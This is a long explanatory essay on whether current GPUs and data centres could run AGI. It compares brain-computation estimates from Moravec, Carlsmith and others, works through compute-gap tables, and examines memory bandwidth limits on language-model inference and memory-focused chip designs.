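Supply shortages can hold a company back even when it has the money. Nesov's estimate about OpenAI concerns a shortage of racks that already existed as a product. Such delays slow AI progress for a year or two, but they give no reason to think AGI will never arrive.

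The physical limits of chips are more permanent. Hennessy points out that the time between generations of transistors is growing, and that the memory on a chip shrinks more slowly than its arithmetic circuits. Manufacturers also can't make a single chip much larger, because the machines that print circuits cover only a small area at a time. Nvidia got around this size limit with Blackwell by joining two chips so that they work as one. Engineers could also stack circuits, but the inner layers are hard to cool and a fault in one layer can ruin the stack.

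Nvidia has made room for AI arithmetic on its chips by cutting back on other abilities, such as the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists need for precise simulations. The 64-bit speed of its top chips peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 has very few 64-bit units left. This supports Dettmers's argument, because Nvidia can't free up more space this way once those units are gone.

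However, estimates of the final limit leave much room for improvement. According to Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued in 2020 that the price of computation would level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Her figure includes gains from specialised chips and cheaper production as well as smaller transistors. At a growth rate of 1.5 times a year, performance per dollar rose less than tenfold between 2020 and 2025, so five of her six orders of magnitude would remain. Even if she was too optimistic by a factor of a thousand, a hundredfold gain would be possible.

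### Dettmers's forecast and the events of 2026

In December 2025, Dettmers suspected that Google's Gemini models marked the start of a plateau. The following year doesn't look like a plateau, given GPT-6 Astra's results on puzzles and mathematics. The model's training on more than 100,000 processors also supports Fu's point about newer clusters.

Astra is weaker evidence against Dettmers's claims about hardware, because much of its puzzle score came from the harness, and most of the later fall in its cost came from using fewer tokens. He had warned that if software improves AI faster than scaling does, expensive data centres will become a burden to their owners. He also allowed for one or two more years of scaling, so a good model in 2026 is compatible with his forecast.

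Dettmers's claim about chips will be easier to check. He accepts that past generations brought large gains but says the last such generation has already come. Epoch AI's figures end in December 2025, when Blackwell chips made up most of the spending, so they can't show whether the next generation, Rubin, is better value. If the trend since the A100 continues, a Rubin chip released two years after its Blackwell counterpart should give about 1.6 times as much performance per dollar at the same precision. If it gives hardly any more, Dettmers will have been right about GPUs, though several years too early. Data centres could still grow by adding chips, but a gaming computer could run AGI only if its current graphics card were already powerful enough.

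## How much computation the human brain performs

Whether a current graphics card is powerful enough for AGI depends on how much computing power AGI needs. Almost everyone who estimates this starts from the brain, because it is the only system that everyone agrees can do the full range of human intellectual work. The figures from Kurzweil, Bostrom and Byrnes are all estimates of the brain's computing power or adjustments to one. If the brain figure is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the compute gap is wrong by the same factor, which is more than the shortfall in the hundredfold view.

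A figure in FLOP/s for the brain means the speed at which a computer could do the brain's work, given the right program. The brain itself doesn't literally perform floating-point operations. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report that Byrnes and *GATE* both draw on, Carlsmith looks for a speed that would be enough for any cognitive task people can do. His examples include solving a complex software problem within an hour and reviewing a paper for the journal *Nature* within a week.

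A speed that is enough to match the brain may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith's summary of the report, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), uses an analogy to explain this and a second problem with estimates of the brain. Suppose you want to know whether you have enough bricks to build a bridge, and you know of only one similar bridge. If it is made of brick, you can count the bricks and learn that, say, 100,000 are enough, but you don't learn how few a better design would need. If it is made of steel, you first have to work out how many bricks can do the job of that much steel.

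A low estimate of the brain's computation supports the view that existing hardware is enough, while a high one doesn't refute it. But a computer that matches the estimated speed may still be inadequate, because Carlsmith assumes that it has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy.

### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its job is fairly simple and robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. On his account, each fibre reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

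100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

or 1,000 million instructions per second. Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives

10⁹ × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

for the whole brain. An instruction is not the same as a FLOP, but the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Moravec checked the result against chess. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check, because a much smaller fraction would have been plausible too. Moravec estimates that people can do general-purpose calculation at less than one instruction per second, so a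 brain can be extremely inefficient at a task it didn't evolve to do.

The step from the retina to the brain is also uncertain. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count instead of size gives a factor of 1,000 and a total of 10¹², which a 16-core desktop processor exceeds. Carlsmith finds that different ways of scaling give factors between 1,000 and a million, or 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. He adds that the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion, adapting to different lighting and signaling that something expected is missing.

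Moravec's figure equals 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron in the brain. He says this is probably too little to simulate a neuron, and that his estimate is for very efficient programs that imitate the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. He predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach the required speed in the 2020s. The RTX 5090 costs $1,999 and reaches 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 32-bit precision, so his hardware forecast was nearly right.

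### Counting the brain's signals

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of imitating the brain's cells. A program doesn't have to imitate everything inside a cell. What happens there can affect the brain's work only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a program that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. The total is

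FLOP/s = standard signalling between neurons + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling has two costs. Whenever a spike arrives at a synapse, the program must calculate its effect on the receiving neuron. At the low and high ends of Carlsmith's ranges, which Byrnes narrowed, this takes

10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

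The program must also decide when each neuron fires, which takes

10¹¹ neurons × 100 FLOP/s = 10¹³ FLOP/s

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000,000 FLOP/s = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Computation per spike and per neuron together come to roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The high end assumes 100 FLOP per spike, which allows for possible complications, and a million FLOP/s per neuron. The latter is enough to run a Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electric currents through the neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider that much detail unnecessary.

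Learning changes the strength of synapses and the behaviour of neurons. Carlsmith is quite uncertain about how much computation this takes, but he thinks various plausible models of it fit within the same range. Some of these processes are slow, so a program could update them less often than it updates spikes.

The brain also has signals other than ordinary spikes. Neurons release gases such as nitric oxide, their electric fields may affect their neighbours, and non-neuronal cells called glia may contribute to the brain's computation. Carlsmith accepts that some of these may be important but doubts that they would add much to the total, because each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's tasks than spikes are.

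Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is required. He finds the arguments for figures below his range more convincing than those for figures above it, and Byrnes favours low figures even more strongly. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the way he found his experts probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates.

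### Vision programs, energy and communication

Carlsmith's functional method starts from a program that does the work of part of the brain, as Moravec's estimate did with the retina. Carlsmith also applies it to the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

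The network is less reliable than a person, so Carlsmith supposes that human-level performance would take a hundred times as much computation, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also supposes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which contains 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The task would then use a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the brain, and the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions widen the range to 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up", so this estimate's agreement with his count of spikes only weakly supports that count. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Eric Drexler also compared AI programs with parts of the brain that do similar tasks, and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than the brain's basic capacity.

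Deep neural networks predict the retina's output better than various older models do, but Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover the whole retina, while Moravec's method needs only 10⁹. Scaling the networks' figure up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The networks need more partly because they capture more of what the retina does, but they may also do a lot of unnecessary arithmetic, and nobody knows how much.

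The limit method uses the brain's energy consumption. Landauer's principle, a result from physics, says that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

If each FLOP erased only one bit, a perfectly efficient computer running on the brain's power supply could perform 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This figure would fall to about 10²¹ FLOP/s for operations on 8-bit numbers, and to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s with current designs for multiplication circuits.

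These limits apply to a computer that works with FLOP, and the brain may work differently. In theory, a machine can do a complicated computation while erasing hardly any bits. Carlsmith still thinks a computer is unlikely to need more FLOP/s than the limit to match the brain, partly because several experts were confident that the number of bits the brain erases per second is far larger than the number of FLOP/s needed.

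The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts uses a measure called traversed edges per second, the rate at which a computer can follow links in a random network. It counts each spike at a synapse as one link followed, which gives the brain a rate of 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The eight supercomputers it examined performed about 500 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. At that ratio, the brain's rate is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts used this range to compare hardware prices with wages.

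AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain has a similar ratio. Paul Christiano made a looser comparison with an Nvidia V100, an accelerator that performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He judged that the brain communicates no better than the chip, which suggests that the brain performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reports both estimates but has not checked them.

### Why some estimates are millions of times higher

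In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulating a human brain, and their answer depended on how much biology the program would include. For the three levels of detail that participants in their workshop considered most plausible, AI Impacts lists these figures:

- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of neurons that exchange spikes
- 10²² FLOP/s for a model that also includes the electrical behaviour of the cells
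- 10²⁵ FLOP/s for a model that also follows the cells' chemistry

Sandberg and Bostrom expected $1 million of ordinary computer hardware to reach the lowest level in 2042. At list price, that sum buys 500 RTX 5090s with a combined speed of about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 32 bits, which is a twentieth of what that level requires.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, which cites figures up to 10³⁰, uses Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation must also produce them through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the person's style but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

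The highest figures would be relevant to AGI only if chemical processes turned out to carry out a large part of the brain's thinking. Which biological details matter is unresolved, according to the report. Large GPU clusters have already run simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. According to the report, memory and the connections between chips now limit such simulations more than processing speed does, and a lack of data about real brains is a more basic problem.

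Another way to get a high estimate is to count the computation an artificial neural network needs to imitate a single neuron. Carlsmith discusses a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues whose deep network could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain, or 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for each of 10¹¹ neurons. That is ten thousand times the top of his own range. Such a network shows that a neuron's responses are complicated, but imitating them may take less arithmetic, since a network can be an inefficient way to reproduce a function, and a brain-like program may not need every detail of the responses.

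Dettmers (2015) estimated almost the same total, 1.075 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, ten years before he argued that chips had almost stopped improving. He thought older estimates left out dendritic spikes, electrical pulses in the branches that receive a neuron's inputs. Researchers had recently found that these pulses help process information. Dettmers therefore compared each neuron to a whole convolutional network, a kind of image-recognition program that applies small filters to its input.

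Most of his total comes from the cerebellum, and especially from its 100 million Purkinje cells, which have about 100,000 synapses each. He gives each cell a filter with 10 × 1,000 × 5 = 50,000 values, and follows its inputs over five steps in time, which makes 500,000 inputs. These numbers come close to his total if every value in the filter multiplies every input:

10⁸ cells × 50,000 × 500,000 × 200 times per second = 5 × 10²⁰ multiplications per second

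with about as many additions. At one FLOP for each spike at each synapse, the same cells firing at the same rate would need only 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Comparing neurons to convolutional networks thus raises the estimate about 500,000-fold.

Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it omits learning, protein chemistry and gene regulation. It is a lower bound for AGI only if nobody can do the same work with less computation, and he calls it arrogant to expect to do so while we don't understand how the brain learns. He argues that evolution optimised the brain thoroughly because it uses so much energy, and that an animal has almost exactly as many neurons as it can feed. He also argues that the claim that people will find better algorithms is unfalsifiable, since only success could settle it.

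One reply is that evolution had to build a brain that runs on 20 watts and fits through a birth canal. Much of its strange design may serve to save energy and space, so a computer without those limits could use a simpler design. Even if the brain's design is as energy-efficient as possible, it may not be the one that needs the fewest operations on a chip. Dettmers's emphasis on the cerebellum also weakens his estimate, because he says that the cerebrum carries out almost all the important functions. If Byrnes is right that the cerebellum mostly compensates for slow nerve signals, an AGI could leave out most of what Dettmers counted.

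Yann LeCun's version of this reply is that birds fly in very complicated ways, but the basic principle of an aeroplane's wing is simple. Dettmers grants that AI needn't copy every detail of the brain, but asks which details it can leave out. That is a fair question. If his own answer were right, running a single human-level AI would take half the peak speed of Colossus 2.

### From brain estimates to compute gaps

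Forecasters on Metaculus predict a slightly different quantity, the computing power that human-level AI will use five years after someone first demonstrates it. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes their January 2023 median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A later version of the forecast, on the page for Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019), has a lower median of 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s from 126 people.

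The forecasters are very unsure. The middle half of the later forecast runs from 3.5 × 10¹⁴ to 5.4 × 10¹⁹, more than five orders of magnitude. The lower end is about the peak speed of an RTX 4090 at 8 bits, so the forecast implies roughly a one-in-four chance that such a card would be fast enough. Byrnes puts the chance at 75%, for a more demanding kind of AGI.

The table converts the estimates into compute gaps, using the peak speeds of one RTX 4090 at 32 bits (8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s) and one Nvidia B300 at 8 bits (5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s). If the chips ran at 30% utilisation, every gap would be 0.5 orders of magnitude larger. Running the RTX 4090 at 8 bits would shrink its gaps by 0.6 orders of magnitude.

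| Estimate | FLOP/s | Gap, one RTX 4090 | Gap, one B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Carlsmith, central judgement | 10¹⁵ | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Carlsmith, count of signals | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | −0.9 to 3.1 | −2.7 to 1.3 |
| Carlsmith, visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | −0.9 to 3.6 | −2.7 to 1.8 |
| AI Impacts, communication | 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 to 3.6 | 0.3 to 1.8 |
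| Metaculus, later median | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Metaculus, January 2023 median | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Carlsmith, retina with deep networks | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ | 2.1 to 6.1 | 0.3 to 4.3 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' neuron, scaled up | 10²¹ | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Dettmers, neurons as convolutional networks | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Carlsmith, energy limit | 7 × 10²¹ | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, three levels of detail | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ | 4.1 to 11.1 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
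| *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, cited range | 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ | 1.1 to 16.1 | −0.7 to 14.3 |

Carlsmith's central figure is 12 times the speed of the gaming card and a fifth of the speed of the accelerator, so one accelerator could match it even at 30% utilisation. Matching the top of his main range would take 20 accelerators at full speed or about 67 at 30% utilisation, a small number for a data centre.

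These estimates depend on some assumptions more than others. Carlsmith's figures for the number of synapses and for the firing rate each vary by a factor of ten. The firing rate matters more if one includes older estimates. Dettmers says that Kurzweil used 200 spikes per second, which is 200 to 2,000 times Carlsmith's rate.

The estimate depends most on how much detail the program must reproduce. Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the same brain differ by seven orders of magnitude, depending only on how much biology the model includes. Estimates for a single neuron differ by eight orders of magnitude, from 100 FLOP/s at the bottom of Carlsmith's range to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s if one takes the deep network at face value.

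Experts disagree about how much computation the brain performs partly because they start from different defaults. Carlsmith found that some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification leaves out nothing important. The evidence is too weak to make either group give up its default. Simple models are the better starting point for estimating what AGI needs, because an AGI only has to do the brain's work and can do it in another way.

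More data might not settle the question quickly. Jonas and Kording (2017), whose experiment Carlsmith describes, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor that they could observe and manipulate freely. The methods found interesting patterns but did not explain how the chip processes information. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm in a wide range of situations. With such a simulation, researchers could remove biological details one at a time to see which ones the worm's behaviour depends on. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* recommends collecting detailed data on worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies for this purpose before attempting to emulate a mammal.

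## Whether memory matters more than processor speed

Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computation do not cover memory. But a graphics card that runs a language model for one person spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, so adding arithmetic units would not make the model write faster.

### Why a faster processor may not help

A model's weights are the parameters by which it multiplies its inputs. To produce a token, the model runs its layers in order, and each layer uses its own weights once. The chip's caches, which sit close to its arithmetic units, are far too small to hold all the weights. The main cache of an Nvidia H100 holds 50 MB, while a model with 10 billion one-byte weights takes up 10 GB. By the time the last layer has finished, the chip has overwritten the first layer's weights in its cache and must fetch them from main memory again for the next token. It can't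 use one fetch to compute several future tokens at once, because each token depends on the one before.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip and short conversations:

time per token = max [ pN / B, 2Nb / C ]

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the chip's speed in FLOP/s and b the number of users it serves at once. The first term is the time to read the weights. The second is the time to do the arithmetic, which is one multiplication and one addition per weight for each user. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the total time is the longer of the two.

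An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second. For one user and 10 billion one-byte weights, the two terms are

reading: 10¹⁰ / 10¹² = 0.01 seconds, or 100 tokens per second

arithmetic: 2 × 10¹⁰ / (8.3 × 10¹³) = 0.00024 seconds, or about 4,000 tokens per second

Memory bandwidth limits the card to about 100 tokens a second. With a hundred times as many cores and the same memory, its processors could handle 400,000 tokens a second, but the card would still write at most about 100. Doubling the bandwidth would double the speed, and so would storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8.

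A hundred tokens a second is still thirty times the speaking rate that Barak assumed. Even if weights filled all 24 GB of the card's memory, the card could read them 42 times a second. If the AGI only has to talk, the card's capacity is a tighter limit than its bandwidth. The bandwidth is enough for a 300 GB model to speak at human speed, but the card can't hold a model that large. Bandwidth matters more if the AGI has to think through many tokens before each one it says.

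A model reading a prompt, unlike one writing text, already has every token, so it can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. The same is true of training. Arithmetic speed usually limits both, so a faster processor helps.

### Many users, many experts and many chips

A company that serves many people can also fetch a weight once and use it for all of them, which is called batching. In the example, the number of users served at once, b, can rise to about 41 before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. Up to that point, each user still gets 100 tokens a second, and the card's total output rises to about 4,000 tokens a second.

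In practice the card runs out of memory first. For each conversation, the model keeps a key-value cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the chip doesn't have to recompute them. The chip has to read this cache for every new token, and different conversations generally can't share one. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the cache of Llama 3 8B, a model about the size of the one in the example, at 0.54 GB for 4,000 tokens of text. With 10 GB of weights loaded, the RTX 4090 has room for 26 such conversations. It then reads 24 GB to generate one token for each conversation and produces about 1,100 tokens a second in total, roughly a quarter of what its arithmetic speed allows. At 128,000 tokens, the cache of a single conversation takes 17 GB and no longer fits in memory with the weights. Newer designs shrink the cache, in one case by about a factor of ten.

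Someone running an AGI at home has no other users to share each reading of the model's weights with, but can get part of the benefit in other ways. The AGI could write several drafts at once, as Barak imagined. Or a small model could predict the next few tokens and the large one could check them all in a single pass. If most of the predictions are right, the card reads the large model's weights once for several tokens.

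A mixture-of-experts model requires less reading from memory because it divides most of its weights among many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses 12.9 billion per token. At one byte per weight, a chip with the memory bandwidth of an RTX 4090 could produce 78 tokens a second with it, compared with 21 for an ordinary model of the same total size. But all 46.7 GB must be in the chip's memory, because the next token may require any of the experts, and the RTX 4090 has room for only about half.

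Batching also works less well with experts, because different users' tokens need different ones. If each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, chosen at random, Erdil calculates that a batch of b tokens uses a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. With s = 32, one token uses 3% of the experts, 32 tokens use 64% and 100 tokens use 96%. A large batch therefore reads almost the whole model anyway. Mixture-of-experts models save the most bandwidth for a lone user, who is also the least likely to have enough memory for one.

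A data centre can divide the weights among many chips, which read their shares at the same time. The chips must then exchange results within every layer, and beyond some number of chips these delays add more time than the extra bandwidth saves. Erdil estimates that GPT-3 runs fastest on 42 H100s, at 148 tokens a second. He concludes that delays between chips limit large systems more than memory bandwidth does, although bandwidth matters more for hobbyists with one card. He also finds the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the square root of a model's size. By that rule, Barak's ten-trillion-parameter model could write about 20 tokens a second on such chips, six times the rate of human speech. So memory makes large models expensive to run, but it doesn't stop a data centre from running them at human speed.

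### The growing gap between arithmetic and memory

Chips' processing speed has grown faster than their memory capacity and bandwidth. By Hennessy's figures, speed rose fiftyfold between Google's second TPU and its seventh, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations per second. Memory capacity and bandwidth each rose only twelvefold, with bandwidth going from 600 to 7,370 GB/s. With 16-bit weights, the second TPU needed a batch size of 77 to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the seventh needs 312. *PAT* (2025) reports a similar change in Nvidia's chips, from 139 operations per byte of bandwidth in the V100 to 312 in the B200.

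Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, expect the gap to keep growing. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. The high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use became 35% more expensive per gigabyte from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary computer memory roughly halved in price from 2022 to 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026 because of demand. The trends in bandwidth and in high-bandwidth memory prices both support Dettmers's argument about moving data.

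Manufacturers can choose a different balance, though. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth and 76% more memory. Some of the imbalance exists because buyers also want chips for training, where arithmetic speed is more useful.

Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. In Hennessy's figures, an access to off-chip memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), which is 13,000 to 26,000 times the 0.1 picojoules needed for a 32-bit integer addition. The gap is smaller for language models, because one access fetches 64 bits, enough for four 16-bit weights, and a 16-bit multiplication takes 1.1 picojoules. Fetching a weight therefore takes about 300 to 600 times as much energy as multiplying by it. High-bandwidth memory reduces this to roughly a quarter, and processing a hundred users in a batch allows each fetched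 weight to be used for a hundred multiplications.

### How much an AGI must store

Whether any of this rules out a gaming computer depends on how large an AGI has to be. Byrnes's original estimate, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is 10 GB. He guesses that GPT-3 would still work well if compressed to 100 GB, and that it would then hold a hundred times as much knowledge of words, celebrities, insects and so on as any person does. A person's knowledge of this kind would therefore take up about 1 GB. He thinks at least 10% of the cortex stores it, so the whole cortex would store about 10 GB. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also end up with 10 GB, a rate that seems too high to him.

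An RTX 4090 can read 10 GB a hundred times a second, which Byrnes thinks is very likely enough for thinking at human speed. He also doubts that a mind reads all its memory for every thought. People often fail to recall something until a friend gives them a hint, so most of what they know must be inactive at any one time. An AGI that worked this way would save bandwidth, much as a mixture-of-experts model does.

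When Byrnes raised his limit to 100 GB, he estimated that Kim Peek's 9,000 books would take only about 3 GB as compressed text. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and nobody knows how much detail he stored. An AGI that needed 100 GB would have to use five RTX 4090s or the PC's main memory. A desktop processor would take over a second to read 100 GB from main memory once, so the gaming computer would then be fast enough only if Byrnes is right that most knowledge stays inactive.

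The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so 10 GB is about a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes gives two reasons why the brain might use so many synapses to store so little information. First, the visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of small patches, each of which probably has to learn to detect edges on its own, while an image-recognition program stores one edge detector and applies it everywhere. Second, synapses calculate as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. The first reason applies mainly to vision, which takes up 18% of the cortex, and the second is a guess.

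One commenter under his post objects that he assumes what he needs to prove, that a language model of 2022 already stores everything human-level language ability requires. Another, who works on AI chips, assumes the brain has 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, which would take 68 terabytes to store at one byte per connection. He estimates that 17 H100s would be fast enough to run such a network, but that storing it would take 850, or 50 times as many, because each has 80 GB of memory.

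Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest still higher figures in *Physical Foundation Models*. They think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence needs 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, because biological neurons behave in more complicated ways than artificial ones. They say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models, and their main aim is to encourage work on hardware that could run them.

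The table shows how many chips each estimate would take if the chips stored nothing else, assuming one byte per synapse or parameter unless otherwise stated.

| Estimate | Memory | RTX 4090s | B300 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 1 | 1 |
| Byrnes, 2024 | 100 GB | 5 | 1 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits | 63 TB | 2,600 | 220 |
| 10¹⁴ synapses | 100 TB | 4,200 | 350 |
| 10¹⁵ parameters | 1,000 TB | 42,000 | 3,500 |
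| 10¹⁸ parameters | 1,000,000 TB | 42 million | 3.5 million |

Colossus 2, with about 116,000 TB, could hold more than a hundred copies of a model with 10¹⁵ parameters, but only about a ninth of one with 10¹⁸. The disputed storage requirement therefore determines whether a gaming computer is enough, but it matters little for the largest data centres unless the highest guesses are right.

### Cannell's objection

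Jacob Cannell thinks synapses are the right thing to count. In *Brain Efficiency*, he gives each one about 5 bits and argues that a single GPU from 2021 is fast enough to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Holding the network would take about a thousand GPUs, which could then run a thousand copies of it at once. He estimates that moving the data to read every connection a hundred times a second would use 300 kW. The brain, which leaves its connections where they are and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, runs on about 10 W by his figures.

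After reading a draft of Byrnes's post, Cannell criticised the 10 GB estimate. As Byrnes understands him, Cannell argued that a compact memory takes more computation to use, so an AGI squeezed into 10 GB would need far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Byrnes also understands him to say that GPT-3 can't contain a hundred times as much linguistic knowledge as a person, because people are more capable.

Byrnes replies to the first point that GPT-3 seems to need no more arithmetic per thought than the language areas of the brain, although it stores its knowledge much more compactly. If compact storage required much more arithmetic, GPT-3 should need far more than those areas do. He replies to the second point that people are more capable because of things such as how they learn, not because they have stored more.

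A commenter illustrates Cannell's first point with computer graphics. A small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it has to use all its weights to work out a single point. A tree or a lookup table takes much more space but finds the point in a few steps. The example shows a real trade-off between memory and computation, but not how steep it would be for an AGI. The commenter also points out that GPT-3 runs less efficiently on a GPU than its operation count suggests, because it spends most of its time reading from memory. This weakens Byrnes's reply if the AGI runs alone on one card, but much less if many copies share the memory reads.

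The brain may also need its extra capacity for learning. In his 2024 corrections, Byrnes suggests that most of this capacity keeps track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would help explain why people learn language from far less text than GPT-3 did. He guesses that this tracking accounts for less than 1% of the brain's signals, which would let an AGI do nearly all its thinking with a small, fast store of what it actually believes. Nobody has built such a system. If an AGI has to learn on the job as people do, and Byrnes's guess is wrong, memory is the most likely reason a gaming computer would fail to run it.

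Cannell's view is less discouraging than it sounds for a data centre, where a thousand GPUs can run a thousand AGIs, or one GPU per AGI. This requires all the copies to use the same weights. Once each copy has learned different things from its own job, the chips have to store and read separate weights for each copy, or at least separate changes to the weights.

### Hardware designed around memory

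Engineers have proposed many ways to narrow the gap between processor speed and memory speed, and some are already in use. High-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked chips, is standard in accelerators. One stack delivered 128 GB/s in 2013 and delivers about 2,000 GB/s in the 2026 version, an increase of 24% a year.

Ma and Patterson recommend research on stacking flash memory, the kind in solid-state drives, in the same way. They estimate that a stack would hold 512 GB instead of 48 at the same reading speed, but use up to twice the power. With eight stacks each, about 25 accelerators could hold 100 TB. But flash is slow to begin each read and wears out after too many writes, so it suits weights that stay fixed. It couldn't hold the key-value cache, and it would be poorly suited to an AGI that constantly updates its weights. SanDisk proposed the idea, and SK Hynix has joined in developing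 it.

Groq and Cerebras instead built and sold chips that keep the weights in fast on-chip memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* reports that a Groq chip reads its memory at 80 TB/s, ten times as fast as a B300, but has only 230 MB of it. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes about 576 chips, which give each user about 300 tokens a second, roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Cerebras makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer and still gets only 44 GB of on-chip memory. Both companies later had to add external memory as models outgrew their chips.

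Another approach puts small processors inside the memory chips, so that most data never has to leave them. Samsung has built such memory with four times as much bandwidth inside the chip as outside, and a prototype from SK Hynix generated about 330 tokens a second with a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The survey describes this as the most promising near-term answer to the memory problem, as a supplement to GPUs. Ma and Patterson are more doubtful about using it in data centres, because programmers would have to split a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact. They prefer putting the processor on a separate chip right next to or under the memory. This allows pieces about a thousand times as large, but stacked designs are harder to cool.

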